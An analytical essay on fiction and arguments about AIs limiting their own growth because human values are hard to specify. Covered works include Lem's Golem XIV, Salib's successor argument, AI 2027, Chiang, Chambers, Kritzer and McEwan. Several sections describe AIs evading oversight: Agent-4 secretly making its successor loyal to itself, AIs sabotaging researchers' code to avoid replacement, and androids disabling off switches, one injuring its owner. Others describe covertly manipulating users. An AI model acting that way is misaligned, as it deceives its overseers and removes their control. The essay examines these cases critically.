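For a time, Golem stays at a level where people can still follow it. According to Bereś, it thinks more than a million times faster than a human, and a device has to stretch a few seconds of its speech into an hour. Owczarek notes that it must also take care not to exceed what people can grasp. Even so, most of what it says is too difficult to publish. *To Hear the Other* points out that the lecture halls gradually empty as Golem realises it can't make its inhuman ideas comprehensible.

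The people who do come ask Golem why it doesn't help them, and it answers as if a child had asked. It says that if it filled the solar system with particles that smothered every nuclear explosion, people would go back to the weapons they used before the atom bomb. If it abolished firearms too, somebody would use genetic engineering to attack a country's unborn children, perhaps so that few were boys or so that each generation was less intelligent than the last, and nobody would know that a war had begun. To prevent that, Golem would have to ban genetic engineering, and with it the cures for many diseases. It would also have to ban a blood substitute that could save millions of heart patients, because somebody might find a way to turn it into poison by remote control. It would end up closing every laboratory and searching every basement.

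Golem concludes that the only way to save people is to change them, and says it has already tried to help by urging them to take over their own evolution. It won't force them to. Richard Popp, the scientist who writes the afterword, explains that Golem thought force was senseless rather than immoral. A machine that tried to change humanity by force would be as crazy as a geometer who tried to make his triangles come out right by brute strength.

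Golem has shown only that disarming people wouldn't bring eternal peace, and it treats a partial success as a failure. A century of wars without nuclear weapons might still kill far fewer people than a century with them, and Golem could disarm people without taking any further steps.

Golem thinks it understands people rather well, as minds that evolved to serve bodies, and it has decided that they use every means they have to resist help. Uncertainty about human values is therefore not its main reason for holding back. A complete list of those values wouldn't change its mind, because the list would presumably include curiosity, privacy and cures for disease, which would lead people to the next weapon.

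Golem's own remedy, however, badly needs such a list. Owczarek explains that people who follow Golem's advice must give up human beings as they are now. They might also give up whatever they had hoped to save, and Golem doesn't seem to regard this as an objection.

Honest Annie's restraint is more worrying, because it depends on nobody disturbing her. She can release nuclear energy by thinking, and Golem says she could do it at a great distance. A terrorist group called the Hussites, short for Humanity Salvation Squad, decides to blow up both machines with a truck full of dynamite. On the first attempt the brakes jam, and on another the radio that controls the truck breaks down. Then two of the group get meningitis, others are caught in a fire, and four die when the dynamite explodes as they load it. The accidents happen farther and farther from the machines. Popp can't prove that Annie caused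 them, but he believes she did. He thinks people were like flies to her, which she shooed away a few times and then swatted without asking why they kept coming back.

At ten past two in the morning, a few hours after the last lecture, both machines briefly draw extra electricity, then stop and never speak again. A month later, investigators find damage that most experts think the machines caused deliberately so that nobody could revive them.

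Popp believes Golem meant the lecture as a farewell. Neither machine could grow any further on Earth, and he thinks Golem also wanted to keep people from being swatted like troublesome flies. He doesn't know whether the two machines went on a journey or met with disaster at the next stage of their growth. Either way, Golem goes silent, and people are left with a dead machine and some lectures that few of them understood.

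### Salib's argument about successors

Golem might have avoided the trap by building the next mind alongside itself, so that Golem would survive if the attempt failed. But it would then have had to consider what the new mind might do to it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an improved AI threatens its original in much the same way that a smarter AI threatens people.

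Many writers on AI risk expect the opposite. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so they assume that an AI able to improve itself will do so, again and again, until nobody can control it. Salib replies with the premises that these same writers use to explain why such an AI would be dangerous:

1. A very capable AI can have any goal at all, including a bad one.
2. Whatever its goal is, it will probably find it useful to protect itself and to gather resources and power.
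3. It is very hard to make sure that an AI has the goals its maker wanted it to have.

None of these premises depends on the maker being human. Salib imagines a paper clip-making machine that builds a smarter one to collect steel for it. The new machine starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on, and the old one can't stop it.

Giving the new machine the same goal might make things worse, though it is the obvious precaution. If each machine's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible itself, they compete for the same steel. The old machine could instead connect them both to a single score that counts every paper clip, whichever of them made it. That would be enough if an AI's goal always matched what its score measures.

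An AI can learn to pursue something that only coincided with a high score during training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. Salib describes an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped it score well. When they moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting more keys than it needed.

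The paper-clip machine may likewise care about bending metal, because bending metal earned it rewards. Suppose a successor rewarded by the same score discovers that casting paper clips is quicker, and comes to care about casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the old machine would regard it as a disaster.

The old machine can't just copy its love of bending into the new one either. With current methods, an AI's real goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read, and the AI probably can't read them any better than its makers can. Like Sledge, it has to tell a more powerful machine what it values without knowing how.

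Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger, and giving a successor its own goals. Salib thinks that seeing the danger comes first, because most people can follow the argument, whereas only a few can build an AI better than the best existing one and nobody can reliably give an AI the right goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while once AIs are about as capable as people, at least if the AIs have any say. People could use the pause to work out how to give AIs the right goals before AIs work it out themselves.

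Understanding a danger doesn't always lead to avoiding it. People understand this one and are still building more powerful machines. GPT-4 could explain the argument clearly when Salib was writing, but that is little evidence of what it would have done if it could have built a successor.

### Reasons to grow anyway

An AI might accept Salib's premises and still find improvements that barely affect its goals. It could move to faster processors, use a better search engine, or make copies of itself and delete them after they finish a job. Similarly, people drink coffee and learn memory tricks without worrying that they will become someone else.

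Salib accepts that better hardware is fairly safe, but doubts it is completely safe. A mind that ran far faster than before would find the outside world very slow, and might come to want different things. Exact copies could also be a problem, because if the original wants to be the one who bends the metal, each copy will want that role for itself.

Many small risks can also add up to a large one. If each change has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the AI's goals alone, a thousand changes have only about a 37 per cent chance of doing so. But early changes might make the AI better at checking later ones. If every change halved the chance of a mistake in the next, the total risk would stay below 0.2 per cent however many changes the AI made. Nobody knows whether a growing mind gets better at checking itself faster than it gets harder to check, and the total risk depends on this.

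The AI might also fully solve the problem of passing on its goals, in which case it would have no reason to stop its own growth. Salib agrees. This would do little to reassure people, since the AI would have learned to pass on its own goals and not theirs.

Some goals may also be much easier to pass on than others. A machine that wants only paper clips could explain its goal to a successor briefly, while one that cared about people as they would like it to would have to pass on everything that the Prime Directive left out. The successor problem might then hold back a machine with good values for longer than one with simple and terrible values, which would make Salib's conclusion alarming rather than reassuring. Salib doubts that any trained machine's goals would be so tidy, and if he is right the difference may be small.

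Competition is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of building a successor that shares its goals. If it could stay as it is for ever, it might well decide not to try. But if it expects its makers to replace it next year with a model that has only a 10 per cent chance of sharing its goals, building its own successor looks like the better option.

Salib thinks AIs could resist this pressure better than people can. There might be only a few of them at first. They might be able to show each other their code to prove they meant to keep an agreement, or recognise each other as exact copies and predict what the others would do. They could also spoil data and put bugs in researchers' programs to stop people from building better AIs.

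Salib suggests that the machines might in this way save people from destroying themselves. Perhaps they would, but they would be deceiving people and taking a decision away from them, much as Asimov's Machines did. They would also be acting partly to avoid being replaced, so people could count on their help only while the machines' interests matched human ones.

An AI might also not mind being replaced. Many parents would give their lives for children who share their values only roughly. Salib allows in a footnote that an AI might gladly make way for a more powerful system that perfectly shared its highest priorities. Such an AI values survival only as a means to its goals. It objects to a successor with different goals, and the more specific its own goals are, the more strongly it objects.

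Golem's goals are fairly general. It says it has no tasks it can't abandon, no heritage to protect and no feelings, and that it wants to find out what existence is and where it leads. A mind on the far side of a zone of silence would probably want to know that too. The successor problem should therefore trouble Golem much less than it troubles the paper-clip machine, and Golem mainly has to fear getting stuck.

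Salib's argument seems right about an AI that has definite goals, can't read them and isn't in a hurry. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because the companies that build AIs are usually in a hurry.

### Agent-4 and Agent-5

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a company tells its AI, Agent-4, to design a successor, Agent-5, that will follow the company's rules. Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, doesn't really share the aims behind those rules, and it secretly plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

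Agent-4 then faces the same difficulty with Agent-5 that people had with Agent-4. Its values are a jumble of drives that sometimes conflict, and it isn't sure it can reproduce them in another mind. It would like to take its time, but the company wants Agent-5 immediately. Agent-4 settles for a goal it is more confident it can instil, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and remove threats so that Agent-4 can go on developing as it wishes, and the two can work out the details later.

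Agent-4 cleverly avoids describing its values by pointing to itself and asking its successor to protect whatever Agent-4 turns out to want. People could try something similar by telling a machine to keep the world safe while humanity works out its own future.

Much then depends on the meaning of "safe". Agent-4's instruction is better than Sledge's Prime Directive because it mentions the freedom to develop, but a more intelligent machine still has to decide what threatens that development and what is part of it. Agent-5 might class some of Agent-4's preferred plans as threats.

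In one of the scenario's two endings, the plan works and Agent-5 stays loyal to Agent-4. In the other, the company slows down, discovers that Agent-4 has been working against it, and shuts Agent-4 down. Delay would have helped Agent-4 understand its own values better, but also given people more time to catch it.

### Andrew and Zima

Two other fictional machines reduce themselves because of what they want to be, not out of fear of what a successor might do.

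In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a household robot called Andrew Martin has a gift for carving wood. He earns money, buys his freedom and starts to wear clothes. Over many years he replaces his metal body with an organic one, and he asks the law to recognise him as a human being. People object that his brain is artificial. Andrew eventually works out that they can't accept a brain that will never die, so he has a surgeon alter his to run down within about a year.

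The Third Law ought to stop Andrew, but he argues that giving up everything he hoped for to keep his body alive would be a worse death. The World President declares him a man on his two-hundredth birthday, and he dies soon afterwards.

Alastair Reynolds's "Zima Blue" (2005) is about Zima, an artist famous for enormous works in a particular shade of blue. He tells a journalist that he began as a small robot that cleaned a swimming pool, and that the blue is the colour of the pool's tiles. Successive owners improved the robot until it could think. For his last work, Zima rebuilds the pool, dives in and shuts down his higher faculties until only a simple machine is left, which cleans the tiles and takes some pleasure in doing it well.

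Andrew and Zima are unusually clear cases of self-limitation because nobody forces them to do it and both understand what they are giving up. Andrew does it because he wants people to accept him, and Zima because he wants to return to a pleasure he understood completely. Neither is motivated by concern that he might have misunderstood people or might harm them, so their stories offer little insight into how to specify human values.

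One useful observation in Andrew's story about learning what people value is that they may give the wrong reason for an objection. People talked about what his brain was made of when they really minded that it was immortal. A robot that took them at their word might have kept looking for better materials. But Andrew works this out before the operation, by thinking about why people keep refusing him, and he learns nothing more about what they want by becoming mortal.

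Zima's final goal is easy to specify because he has given up almost everything that would complicate it. The young woman who built the original robot wanted only a clean pool, and she could have told it that in one sentence.

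## Slow growth as a way to learn what people value

A machine that looked after people would have to know far more than one that cleaned a swimming pool. If nobody can write all of that knowledge down, the machine may have to learn it gradually, as children do. Slow growth would then help it learn as well as limit the damage from its mistakes.

### Bringing up a digient

*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010) follows a group of artificial creatures called digients over about a dozen years. A company called Blue Gamma sells them as talking pets that live in a virtual world. A new digient knows almost nothing. Blue Gamma first runs it at high speed, fitting a few months of learning to see and move into about a week. When the digient is ready for language and social contact, the company slows it to real time, because from then on it has to learn from people. Ana Alvarado, a former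 zookeeper, trains the company's own digients, and customers raise the rest.

One owner writes on a forum that her digient, Natasha, hugged a playmate who had hurt himself, and that she praised Natasha lavishly. Natasha then pushed someone else over, hugged him when he cried, and looked round for more praise. She had correctly learned that hugging a crying digient earns praise. Her owner could see that Natasha had missed the point, but might have struggled to state it in advance, and a rule against pushing people over would cover only the mistake Natasha had already made.

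The AI in Salib's example, which kept collecting keys it didn't need, made much the same error. Because Natasha lives at human speed and her owner is watching, her error only makes one digient cry. At a thousand times the speed, she could have knocked over every digient in the playground before anyone noticed.

Some owners try to skip the difficult parts. When a digient called Coco becomes disobedient, her owner twice restores an earlier saved copy, but Coco ends up just as disobedient each time. Ana replies that people who keep doing this will spend months on a digient that never gets older. She suspects that Coco has to go through the difficult phase to mature.

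Researchers at an AI institute later try to do without owners. They put copies of digients that can read on private islands with books and teaching software, and run the islands at high speed, hoping a miniature civilisation will develop. The digients keep up their lessons for a while out of habit, but with nobody to encourage them, they gradually turn everything into a toy and lose their skills. The researchers then add automatic rewards and hardships. A few populations avoid going feral, but none progresses towards technology.

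The researchers blame the digients' artificial genome, but Derek Brooks, who designs the digients' bodies and is raising two of them, Marco and Polo, thinks the researchers are at fault because a complex mind can't develop without other minds to bring it up. He is probably right, but the experiment doesn't prove it. To separate the effect of speed from the effect of neglect, human carers would have to raise the same digients at the same speed, which is too fast for any human.

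Another breed, called Sophonce, does learn quickly. Its designers wanted digients that software could teach, so they made them asocial and obsessive, and a few will happily study for weeks with hardly any human contact. They beat Blue Gamma's digients at maths, which a program can mark at any speed, but nobody in the book has a program that can tell whether a hug was kind. When Ana's digient, Jax, tries to talk to a Sophonce digient trained on logic puzzles, it can only tell him that it wants to solve puzzles. A Sophonce digient called Andro is an excellent personal assistant but will work only for the man who trained him, and that man needs several years to raise a version that will work for anyone else.

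### What can't be hurried

Ana eventually tries to interest Exponential, a maker of household robots, in the digients. Its researchers want a superhuman intelligence but don't want to raise one. Ana thinks they will wait forever, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible" and the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create.

The phrase comes from mathematics. A string of digits is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string will produce it. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, so they are compressible, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly isn't. Ana means that no set of rules shorter than the experience itself would teach a mind the same things. *a gift* (The Cultural Gutter, 2010) identifies this as the book's key speculation.

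Ana is talking about common sense and judgement, and she doesn't mention values. It seems fair to extend the idea to values, since Natasha's trouble with kindness was that she misjudged when a hug is kind.

Even if Ana is right that experience can't be compressed, acquiring it needn't be slow, because her claim is about how much experience a mind needs and a digient can live through months in a week. Jax can't live through twenty years in a month because the people he learns from live at the ordinary speed. A digient could still mature faster than a child. Digients can do their equivalent of sleeping very quickly, and some owners share a digient with people in other time zones to speed up its development. A child who is awake for sixteen hours a day has about 117,000 waking hours in twenty years. A digient with company round the clock could have as many in a little over thirteen. Anyone could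 then copy it, so the thirteen years would be needed only once.

Ana also tells Exponential that enough grown digients could one day raise the next generation at high speed, without people. She isn't confident that this would produce the geniuses Exponential hopes for. It would be a worse way to teach human values, because digients that grew up among other digients would presumably learn what digients value.

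Language models are a more serious challenge to Ana's view. They learn from writing, a record of experience that took people thousands of years to produce and that a machine can get through in months. If Heylighen is right that they also absorb values from it, a machine may be able to learn from other people's experience without a childhood of its own. Chiang's researchers gave the islanders libraries to no effect, but those digients had to want to read, and a language model doesn't. Writing is less useful for unsettled values, because nobody has yet written about the choices people still have to make.

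### Who decides when a digient is ready

In Chiang's book, people decide how quickly the digients gain independence, and the digients mostly want it sooner. Marco and Polo want Derek to turn them into corporations, which would let them own property and make their own decisions. He tells them they aren't old enough. Marco asks whether being ready means always agreeing with Derek, and Derek has to admit that it doesn't.

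Marco has found a difficulty with raising a machine to share human values. If the machine never disagrees with its teacher, it may have learned only how to please, as Natasha did. If it does disagree, the teacher has to decide whether the disagreement is a mistake or a mature opinion, and Derek has little to judge by except his own opinion.

Marco does hold himself back once. He wants the right to edit his own reward map, the part of him that determines what he enjoys, but says he wouldn't use that right because he might make a mistake that stopped him from fixing it. This is a good reason for self-limitation, although he is protecting his own values rather than anybody else's.

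He is much less careful about letting other people edit the map. The company Binary Desire wants copies of the digients to train as sexual partners who will fall in love with its customers. Marco sees nothing wrong with this, since Blue Gamma already shaped what he likes. Derek replies that Blue Gamma made him enjoy food without deciding which food he had to enjoy, but Marco doesn't see much difference.

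Ana would accept a digient's consent to such a change only if he had already experienced jobs and relationships. But the virtual world the digients grew up in has closed, and they live in a nearly empty private copy of it, where they can't experience either. Moving them to the new world costs more than their owners can afford, and Binary Desire has offered to pay. The only other hope is for Ana to take a job that requires her to wear a drug patch that makes her love the digients she trains, and try to persuade her employer to pay. Derek signs the contract with Binary Desire, largely to spare her that job.

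The digients grow so slowly that they outlast the company that made them and the world they lived in, and somebody has to pay for each extra year. A man from Exponential asks Ana how many generations it would take to produce a genius, and she has no answer. His colleague objects that the company wants products and she is offering it employees. Ana can't overcome this objection because she believes that a digient with twenty years of experience has lived a life, as has every copy of it, and that people owe it some respect. If she is right, anyone who teaches a machine values this way ends up with somebody who has their own interests.

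### A robot that asks people what they need

In Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), factory robots on a moon called Panga became conscious generations before the story begins. People offered them a place in human society, but the robots chose to go into the wilderness and observe things that nobody had designed. People promised not to follow them and left it to the robots to get in touch if they ever wanted to.

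The robots could have kept replacing their parts forever. Instead, they decided to wear out like everything else in the forest, and they build new robots from the remains of old ones. As a result, none of the current robots has ever worked for people. Mosscap, a robot built in the wild from older parts, has never met a human when it volunteers to find out how people are doing. It plans to ask them what they need and how it can help.

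The first person Mosscap meets is Dex, a monk who cycles between villages, serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Dex tells Mosscap that its question is impossible because everybody would answer it differently. Dex is good at a job that people appreciate and has everything they are supposed to want, yet they are unhappy and don't know why. Questioning Dex wouldn't reveal the answer, because Dex doesn't know it. Mosscap can't work it out either. It makes Dex a cup of tea and tells them that a person is allowed simply to live in the world and doesn't have to earn this by being useful.

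In the sequel, *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022), the two travel through the villages, and Mosscap asks its question wherever they go. People on Panga have food, homes and medicine, so many ask for help with small jobs, and others can't think of anything. By the end, Mosscap discovers that it can't say what it needs itself, and the two friends put off going to the City.

Mosscap doesn't find a single answer, partly because it asks two questions that sound alike. "What do people need?" has no useful answer on Panga, where everyone already has the things that all people need. People can often answer "What do you need?", but each answer applies only to the person who gave it, and only until somebody has done the job they asked for. Mosscap can't combine these answers into a report to take back to the forest.

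To keep up with such answers, a machine would have to keep asking. If Panga had ten million people and Mosscap spent ten minutes with each, it would need about 190 years, and most of the people it had started with would be dead by the end. A thousand robots could speak to everyone in ten weeks, but they would then have to start again.

Mosscap's method is much better than that of Williamson's humanoids, who also came to serve people but told Underhill that he had no choice. It works partly because little is at stake. If Mosscap misunderstands someone and repairs the wrong thing, it can apologise. It also helps that people on Panga seldom want things at each other's expense. If two families needed the same house, asking them both would reveal the conflict but not how to resolve it.

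The robots wear out because they want to belong to nature, and they would presumably do so even if they understood people perfectly. Their slow and limited lives therefore also have little to do with doubt about human values.

### An AI that helps three people

Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please" (first published in Clarkesworld, January 2015) is about a machine that knows a great deal about people before it tries to help them. According to Tor Teen, the publisher of her novels, the story won the Hugo and Locus awards. The narrator is a search engine that has become conscious without its makers noticing. It knows where its users live, what they buy and what they are ashamed of. It tells the reader, "I probably know you better than you know yourself," in a passage quoted in Diabolical Plots' *Hugo Short Story Review*.

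The AI wants to use this knowledge to do good, so it looks for a moral code to follow. A blog post, *Cat Pictures, Please* (2017), quotes it calling these codes "ethical flow charts", one for each religion and dozens more. The AI feels a little odd about the religious ones, since it knows its creators were programmers in Mountain View, California. According to Writing Atlas' *Cat Pictures Please*, it finds that the codes mostly suit beings with bodies, and that people don't really follow them anyway.

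Kritzer's AI prefers Bruce Sterling's story "Maneki Neko", in which a benevolent network tells people to do small favours for strangers, who do favours for others in turn. The people in Sterling's story know about the arrangement and carry out the instructions, but the users of Kritzer's AI don't know it exists, so it has to work through adverts and search results.

The AI could try to help everyone at once, but it picks one woman, Stacy, because it likes her cat pictures. This is a real case of slowing down, and a sensible one, because the AI can try out its help on one person before offering it to others. Stacy is depressed and hates her job. The AI shows her better jobs and makes sure the right employers see her CV, and she gets a job she enjoys. She ignores its adverts for therapy, so it shows them to her best friend, who talks her into going.

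Next the AI tries to help Bob, a married pastor who preaches against homosexuality and secretly looks for men online. He doesn't seem to respond to articles about coming out, so the AI tries to arrange for him to meet a man who will recognise him, hoping the man will encourage him to be open. It can't observe what happens when they meet, so it gets impatient and moves on.

The third person the AI tries to help is Bethany, who has a bad boyfriend and no full-time work. She ignores the therapy adverts too. When she gets into debt, the AI helps her raise 300 dollars from other people, and she spends it on shoes that hurt her feet. Exasperated, it tells the reader what it could do "if she would just let me run her life for a week". Then it gives up helping people.

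A few months later, the AI finds that Bob has come out, moved to Iowa, found a boyfriend, and started volunteering at a homeless shelter. This encourages the AI so much that it starts helping people again, with a dating site for people who submit pictures of their cats.

The AI nearly counted Bob as a failure because it looked too soon. An AI can instantly read everything Bob has ever typed, but it has to wait to find out whether he becomes happier. Knowing a lot about people also did not always let it predict what they would do. It knew Bethany's spending habits in detail but wrongly expected her to pay the credit card bill.

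The AI has also learned less from the three cases than it seems to think. If it started with no idea how often its help works, two successes in three attempts would leave a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is between about 19 and 93 per cent. It also doesn't know what would have happened without its help, and Bob might have come out anyway. It stopped after one disappointment and started again after one success, which is a poor way to decide whether to carry out its plans to rearrange people's lives.

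In *Kindness Constructed in Technology*, King describes the AI as one that would improve people's lives without manipulating or harming them. That seems too generous. Stacy never learns why her friend is suddenly keen on therapy. Bob could have lost his marriage, his job and his reputation in a week if the man who recognised him had been less kind. As it was, his wife left him, and nobody in the story asks how she is. The AI stops interfering with Bethany because this isn't working, and it never seriously considers that she might be entitled to buy the shoes.

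The dating site is an improvement in one respect, since the people who join it have at least said they want to meet somebody. Kritzer's AI is also more modest in the opening of her later novel *Catfishing on CatNet* (2019), where it admits that having access to knowledge doesn't always mean understanding it, and that it doesn't entirely understand people.

### Stories in which a machine slows itself

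The argument for waiting suggests an obvious plot in which a powerful machine could grow much faster but decides not to, because neither it nor anyone else can say what people value. No well-known story appears to have exactly this plot, including prominent fiction from 2025 and 2026, although an obscure short story could easily exist.

Writers seem to find fast growth more interesting than slow growth. Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) includes Williams's novel about Prime Intellect and Charles Stross's *Accelerando*. Another book on the list, Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), has a region of the galaxy where minds stay slow, but the laws of physics impose that limit and the minds don't choose it.

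In October 2024 a blogger asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for a story in which a very capable AI relies on philosophical arguments and decides to minimise harmful technology. Claude wrote *ARIA* (2024), subtitled "The Great Pause". ARIA wakes up, spends three weeks silently reading philosophy, and then asks to speak in public with ethicists and political leaders. It tells them that human technology has advanced faster than human ethics, and chooses to slow progress, which people had hoped it would speed up. Over the following months it works with international bodies to change social media, turn weapons research towards defence, and dismantle or restrict surveillance.

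The plot sounds similar, but ARIA's reason for slowing progress is different. ARIA sorts technologies into those that serve human flourishing and those that undermine it, which requires a fairly complete idea of human flourishing. A machine unsure whether it had such an idea would have as much reason to hesitate over the Great Pause as over the progress the Pause prevents. ARIA also slows other people's work far more than its own. It never holds back its own growth, apart from the three weeks of reading and a remark that it could have pushed humanity towards a transhuman future.

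The story is slight as literature. It runs to a few hundred words and has no named human character. Some people complain of regression, but nobody falls ill waiting for a treatment that the Pause has delayed. The blogger had also supplied the conclusion in the request, so Claude only had to work out how the story would reach it.

Agent-4, the AI in *AI 2027*, has a motive much closer to the one in the missing plot, but the values it can't specify are its own, and its owner won't let it slow down.

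| Work | Who sets the pace | Why | What the missing plot would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | The digients' carers | Judgement takes experience | A machine that chooses to grow slowly |
| Chambers, the Monk and Robot books | The robots | They want to live as part of nature | Great power, and doubt about people as the motive |
| Kritzer, "Cat Pictures Please" | The AI | It isn't sure how to help | A limit on its own growth, and a better reason for stopping than frustration |
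| *ARIA* | The AI | Technology has outrun ethics | Doubt about what is good for people |
| Lem, *Golem XIV* | The machine | It can't foresee the next level of mind | Concern for human values |
| *AI 2027* (Agent-4) | The company | It wants a successor immediately | Freedom to slow down, and doubt about human values |

The gap may exist because a machine that waits gives a writer little to describe and, if its doubts are sound, the story can't easily end with the machine discovering the answer. The drama would have to come from the people who needed help in the meantime, and from what the machine said to them. Lem made a good plot from a machine that worked slowly, but that machine, built by Trurl, was destroying the world.

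## Machines that shut down or leave

A machine that can't work out how to help people could keep asking them what they need, as Mosscap does, or it could give up and withdraw. Withdrawal is self-limitation only if the machine could have stayed. Asimov's Giskard isn't an example, because he stopped when his mind broke down, not by choice.

A machine's departure doesn't by itself show restraint, because a machine that leaves out of boredom is as unable to rule people as one that leaves out of concern for them. A reasonable test is whether the machine would have stayed if leaving had been worse for people. Asimov's Machines pass this test because the First Law would have kept them at work if they had thought people still needed them. Honest Annie's silence is harder to classify because she never told anyone what she wanted.

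### Twenty-five androids

Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019) is set in London in an alternative 1982 in which Britain loses the Falklands War. The mathematician Alan Turing, who in reality died in 1954, is alive at seventy and has made great advances in AI. A company has put twenty-five androids on sale, twelve called Adam and thirteen called Eve. Charlie Friend, who trades shares from his flat, spends £86,000 of his inheritance on an Adam.

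Turing keeps in touch with fifteen of the owners. He tells Charlie that eleven of the androids have found ways to disable their off switch and that two of those soon destroyed themselves, according to *Gespräche zwischen Charlie und Alan Turing*, a University of Cologne guide from Literarische Bilder unserer Zeit. Croft's *Paranoid Androids* describes two Eves in Riyadh who choose destruction together over sexual slavery. It also mentions an Adam in British Columbia who prefers brain death to watching more of Canada's forests disappear. This Adam damages his own mind until he is barely aware of anything. Reynolds's Zima also shuts down his higher faculties, but he does so to return to a life he had enjoyed.

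It seems odd that a machine would disable its off switch and then destroy itself. Turing explains this as a kind of adolescence. The androids discover that being conscious is valuable, so they protect it. They then go through a short, hopeful period of talking about ideals, and despair when they learn more about the world. Disabling the switch also takes a decision away from the owner, so an android that later shuts down does so entirely by its own choice.

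### Turing's explanations

Turing gives Charlie one explanation for the androids' despair when they first talk at length and another near the end of the book. In the first, he says that the androids are rational and well disposed to others, and that the world throws them into a "hurricane of contradictions". People let millions die of diseases they know how to cure, and they ruin the only planet they have. Humans live with this and still manage to be happy, but the androids succumb to what he calls "machine sadness".

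Later he says of the androids that "they couldn't understand us, because we couldn't understand ourselves." In his view, they were badly equipped to understand human decisions because emotion, bias and self-delusion distort people's principles.

An android could fully understand greed and still despair at it, as some people do. The Eves in Riyadh probably understood their situation better than Turing's later explanation implies. If Croft is right about their motive, they were escaping from slavery, and a complete account of human values would only have helped them better understand why they wanted to leave.

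Turing is also in a poor position to know, because he took his own Adam apart immediately and never lived with one. He relies on owners who may not want to describe how they treated theirs. Colella (2023), in *The Science of Fiction*, notes that Charlie starts looking for signs of despair in his own Adam only after Turing tells him about it. In her view, Charlie's belief that the machine is conscious comes more from Turing's theories than from anything Adam does.

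Turing's later explanation is still worth taking seriously because it would apply even to a machine that nobody mistreated. If people can't explain how they decide when to follow their principles, they can't explain it to a machine either. McEwan uses the android who doesn't despair to show what might follow from this.

### The Adam who stays

Charlie's Adam also disables his off switch, and he breaks Charlie's wrist when Charlie reaches for it. But he stays in the flat, and he is the only one of the androids who says he has fallen in love. He loves Charlie's girlfriend, Miranda. After one night with her, he promises Charlie that it won't happen again, and he writes her two thousand haikus instead. This is a small case of restraint. Adam is much stronger than Charlie and his feelings haven't changed, but he gives up sleeping with Miranda for Charlie's sake while staying involved with them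 both.

Adam is less flexible about right and wrong. Years earlier, Peter Gorringe raped Miranda's friend Mariam, who later killed herself. Miranda took revenge by sleeping with Gorringe and then accusing him of raping her, and he went to prison. After Gorringe's release, Adam records him confessing to raping Mariam. Charlie wants the police to have the confession but asks Adam to cut the parts that incriminate Miranda. Adam gives the police the evidence against her as well.

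Adam has also been trading shares for Charlie, far more successfully than Charlie ever did. The couple plan to spend the profits on a house, but Adam gives the money to charity. *Ian McEwan spins a sci-fi love triangle*, the Los Angeles Times' review of the novel, quotes Adam's defence: "Every need I addressed was greater than yours." Miranda is sentenced to six months in prison, which endangers the couple's plan to adopt Mark, a small boy whose parents mistreated him. Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer.

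Charlie and Miranda would probably have agreed beforehand that lying to a court is wrong and that poor people need money more than they do. Like most people, they hold these principles, break them and live with the contradiction. A machine that learned only the principles would learn a morality that hardly anybody practises. Adam acts on that morality, and the people who taught it to him find him unbearable.

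The fictional Turing uses lying as his example. A designer could forbid a machine to lie, but social life depends on harmless and even helpful untruths, and nobody knows how to write an algorithm for the white lie that spares a friend embarrassment. *Turing's Missing Algorithm* (Kopka and Schaffeld, 2020) quotes a 1950 passage in which the real Turing made a similar point. A driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones still doesn't know what to do if a fault turns on both lights at once. Stopping may be safest, but even that could cause trouble later, and Turing agreed that no set of rules could cover every such case.

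### Could a better learner learn the exceptions?

Kopka and Schaffeld read Adam as an embodiment of Immanuel Kant's ethics, in which duties hold whatever the consequences. Kant notoriously argued that you shouldn't lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. In their reading, Adam's programmers gave him a rigid morality of right and wrong acts, which fails when he meets a woman who did the wrong thing for a good reason.

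Colella compares Adam to King Midas. She thinks he pursues one fixed goal, a strict morality that his makers built in, which doesn't quite match what the people around him want. She adds that he works in secret, so Charlie and Miranda find out what he is optimising for only when it is too late to object.

Both readings are plausible, but neither fits everything Adam does. When he reports Miranda, he insists that "truth is everything", which is close to Kant's view. When he gives the money away, he compares how much different people need it, which is closer to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good. A machine with a single rule would have trouble doing both. Adam seems to apply several ideals that people publicly admire, such as honesty and generosity, more consistently than people do.

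If so, the fault may be in what Adam learned as well as in what his makers wrote. McEwan suggested this himself in a 2019 talk that shares the novel's title, saying that Adam's morality comes from some hardwiring and a great deal of learning, as a person's does. The philosopher David Chalmers asked why a machine that learned from us would turn out so ruthless. McEwan replied that Adam is a little better than us. When Chalmers asked by whose standards, McEwan changed the subject to a scene about Shakespeare.

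Chalmers's question raises a strong objection to the novel. People's exceptions to their principles are easy to observe. Anyone who watches a family for a week will hear several white lies, and a machine able to discuss Shakespeare should be able to notice them. Language models have picked up white lies from human writing without anyone writing an algorithm for them. So the fictional Turing seems too pessimistic when he says nobody knows how to teach a machine to lie.

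Adam complains to Charlie that nearly everything he has read in the world's literature describes some kind of human failure. He already knows that people lie for love, and he considers it a mistake.

To do better, he would need to know which exceptions are mistakes. Almost everybody would defend a kind lie about an ugly jumper. Miranda's perjury is harder to defend, because it got a rapist punished for a rape he hadn't committed. Editing the recording, as Charlie asks, would protect a child's adoption, but also Charlie's own household. Counting how often people do such things doesn't help. People keep money that others need far more often than they lie to a court for a dead friend, but that doesn't make keeping the money easier to justify.

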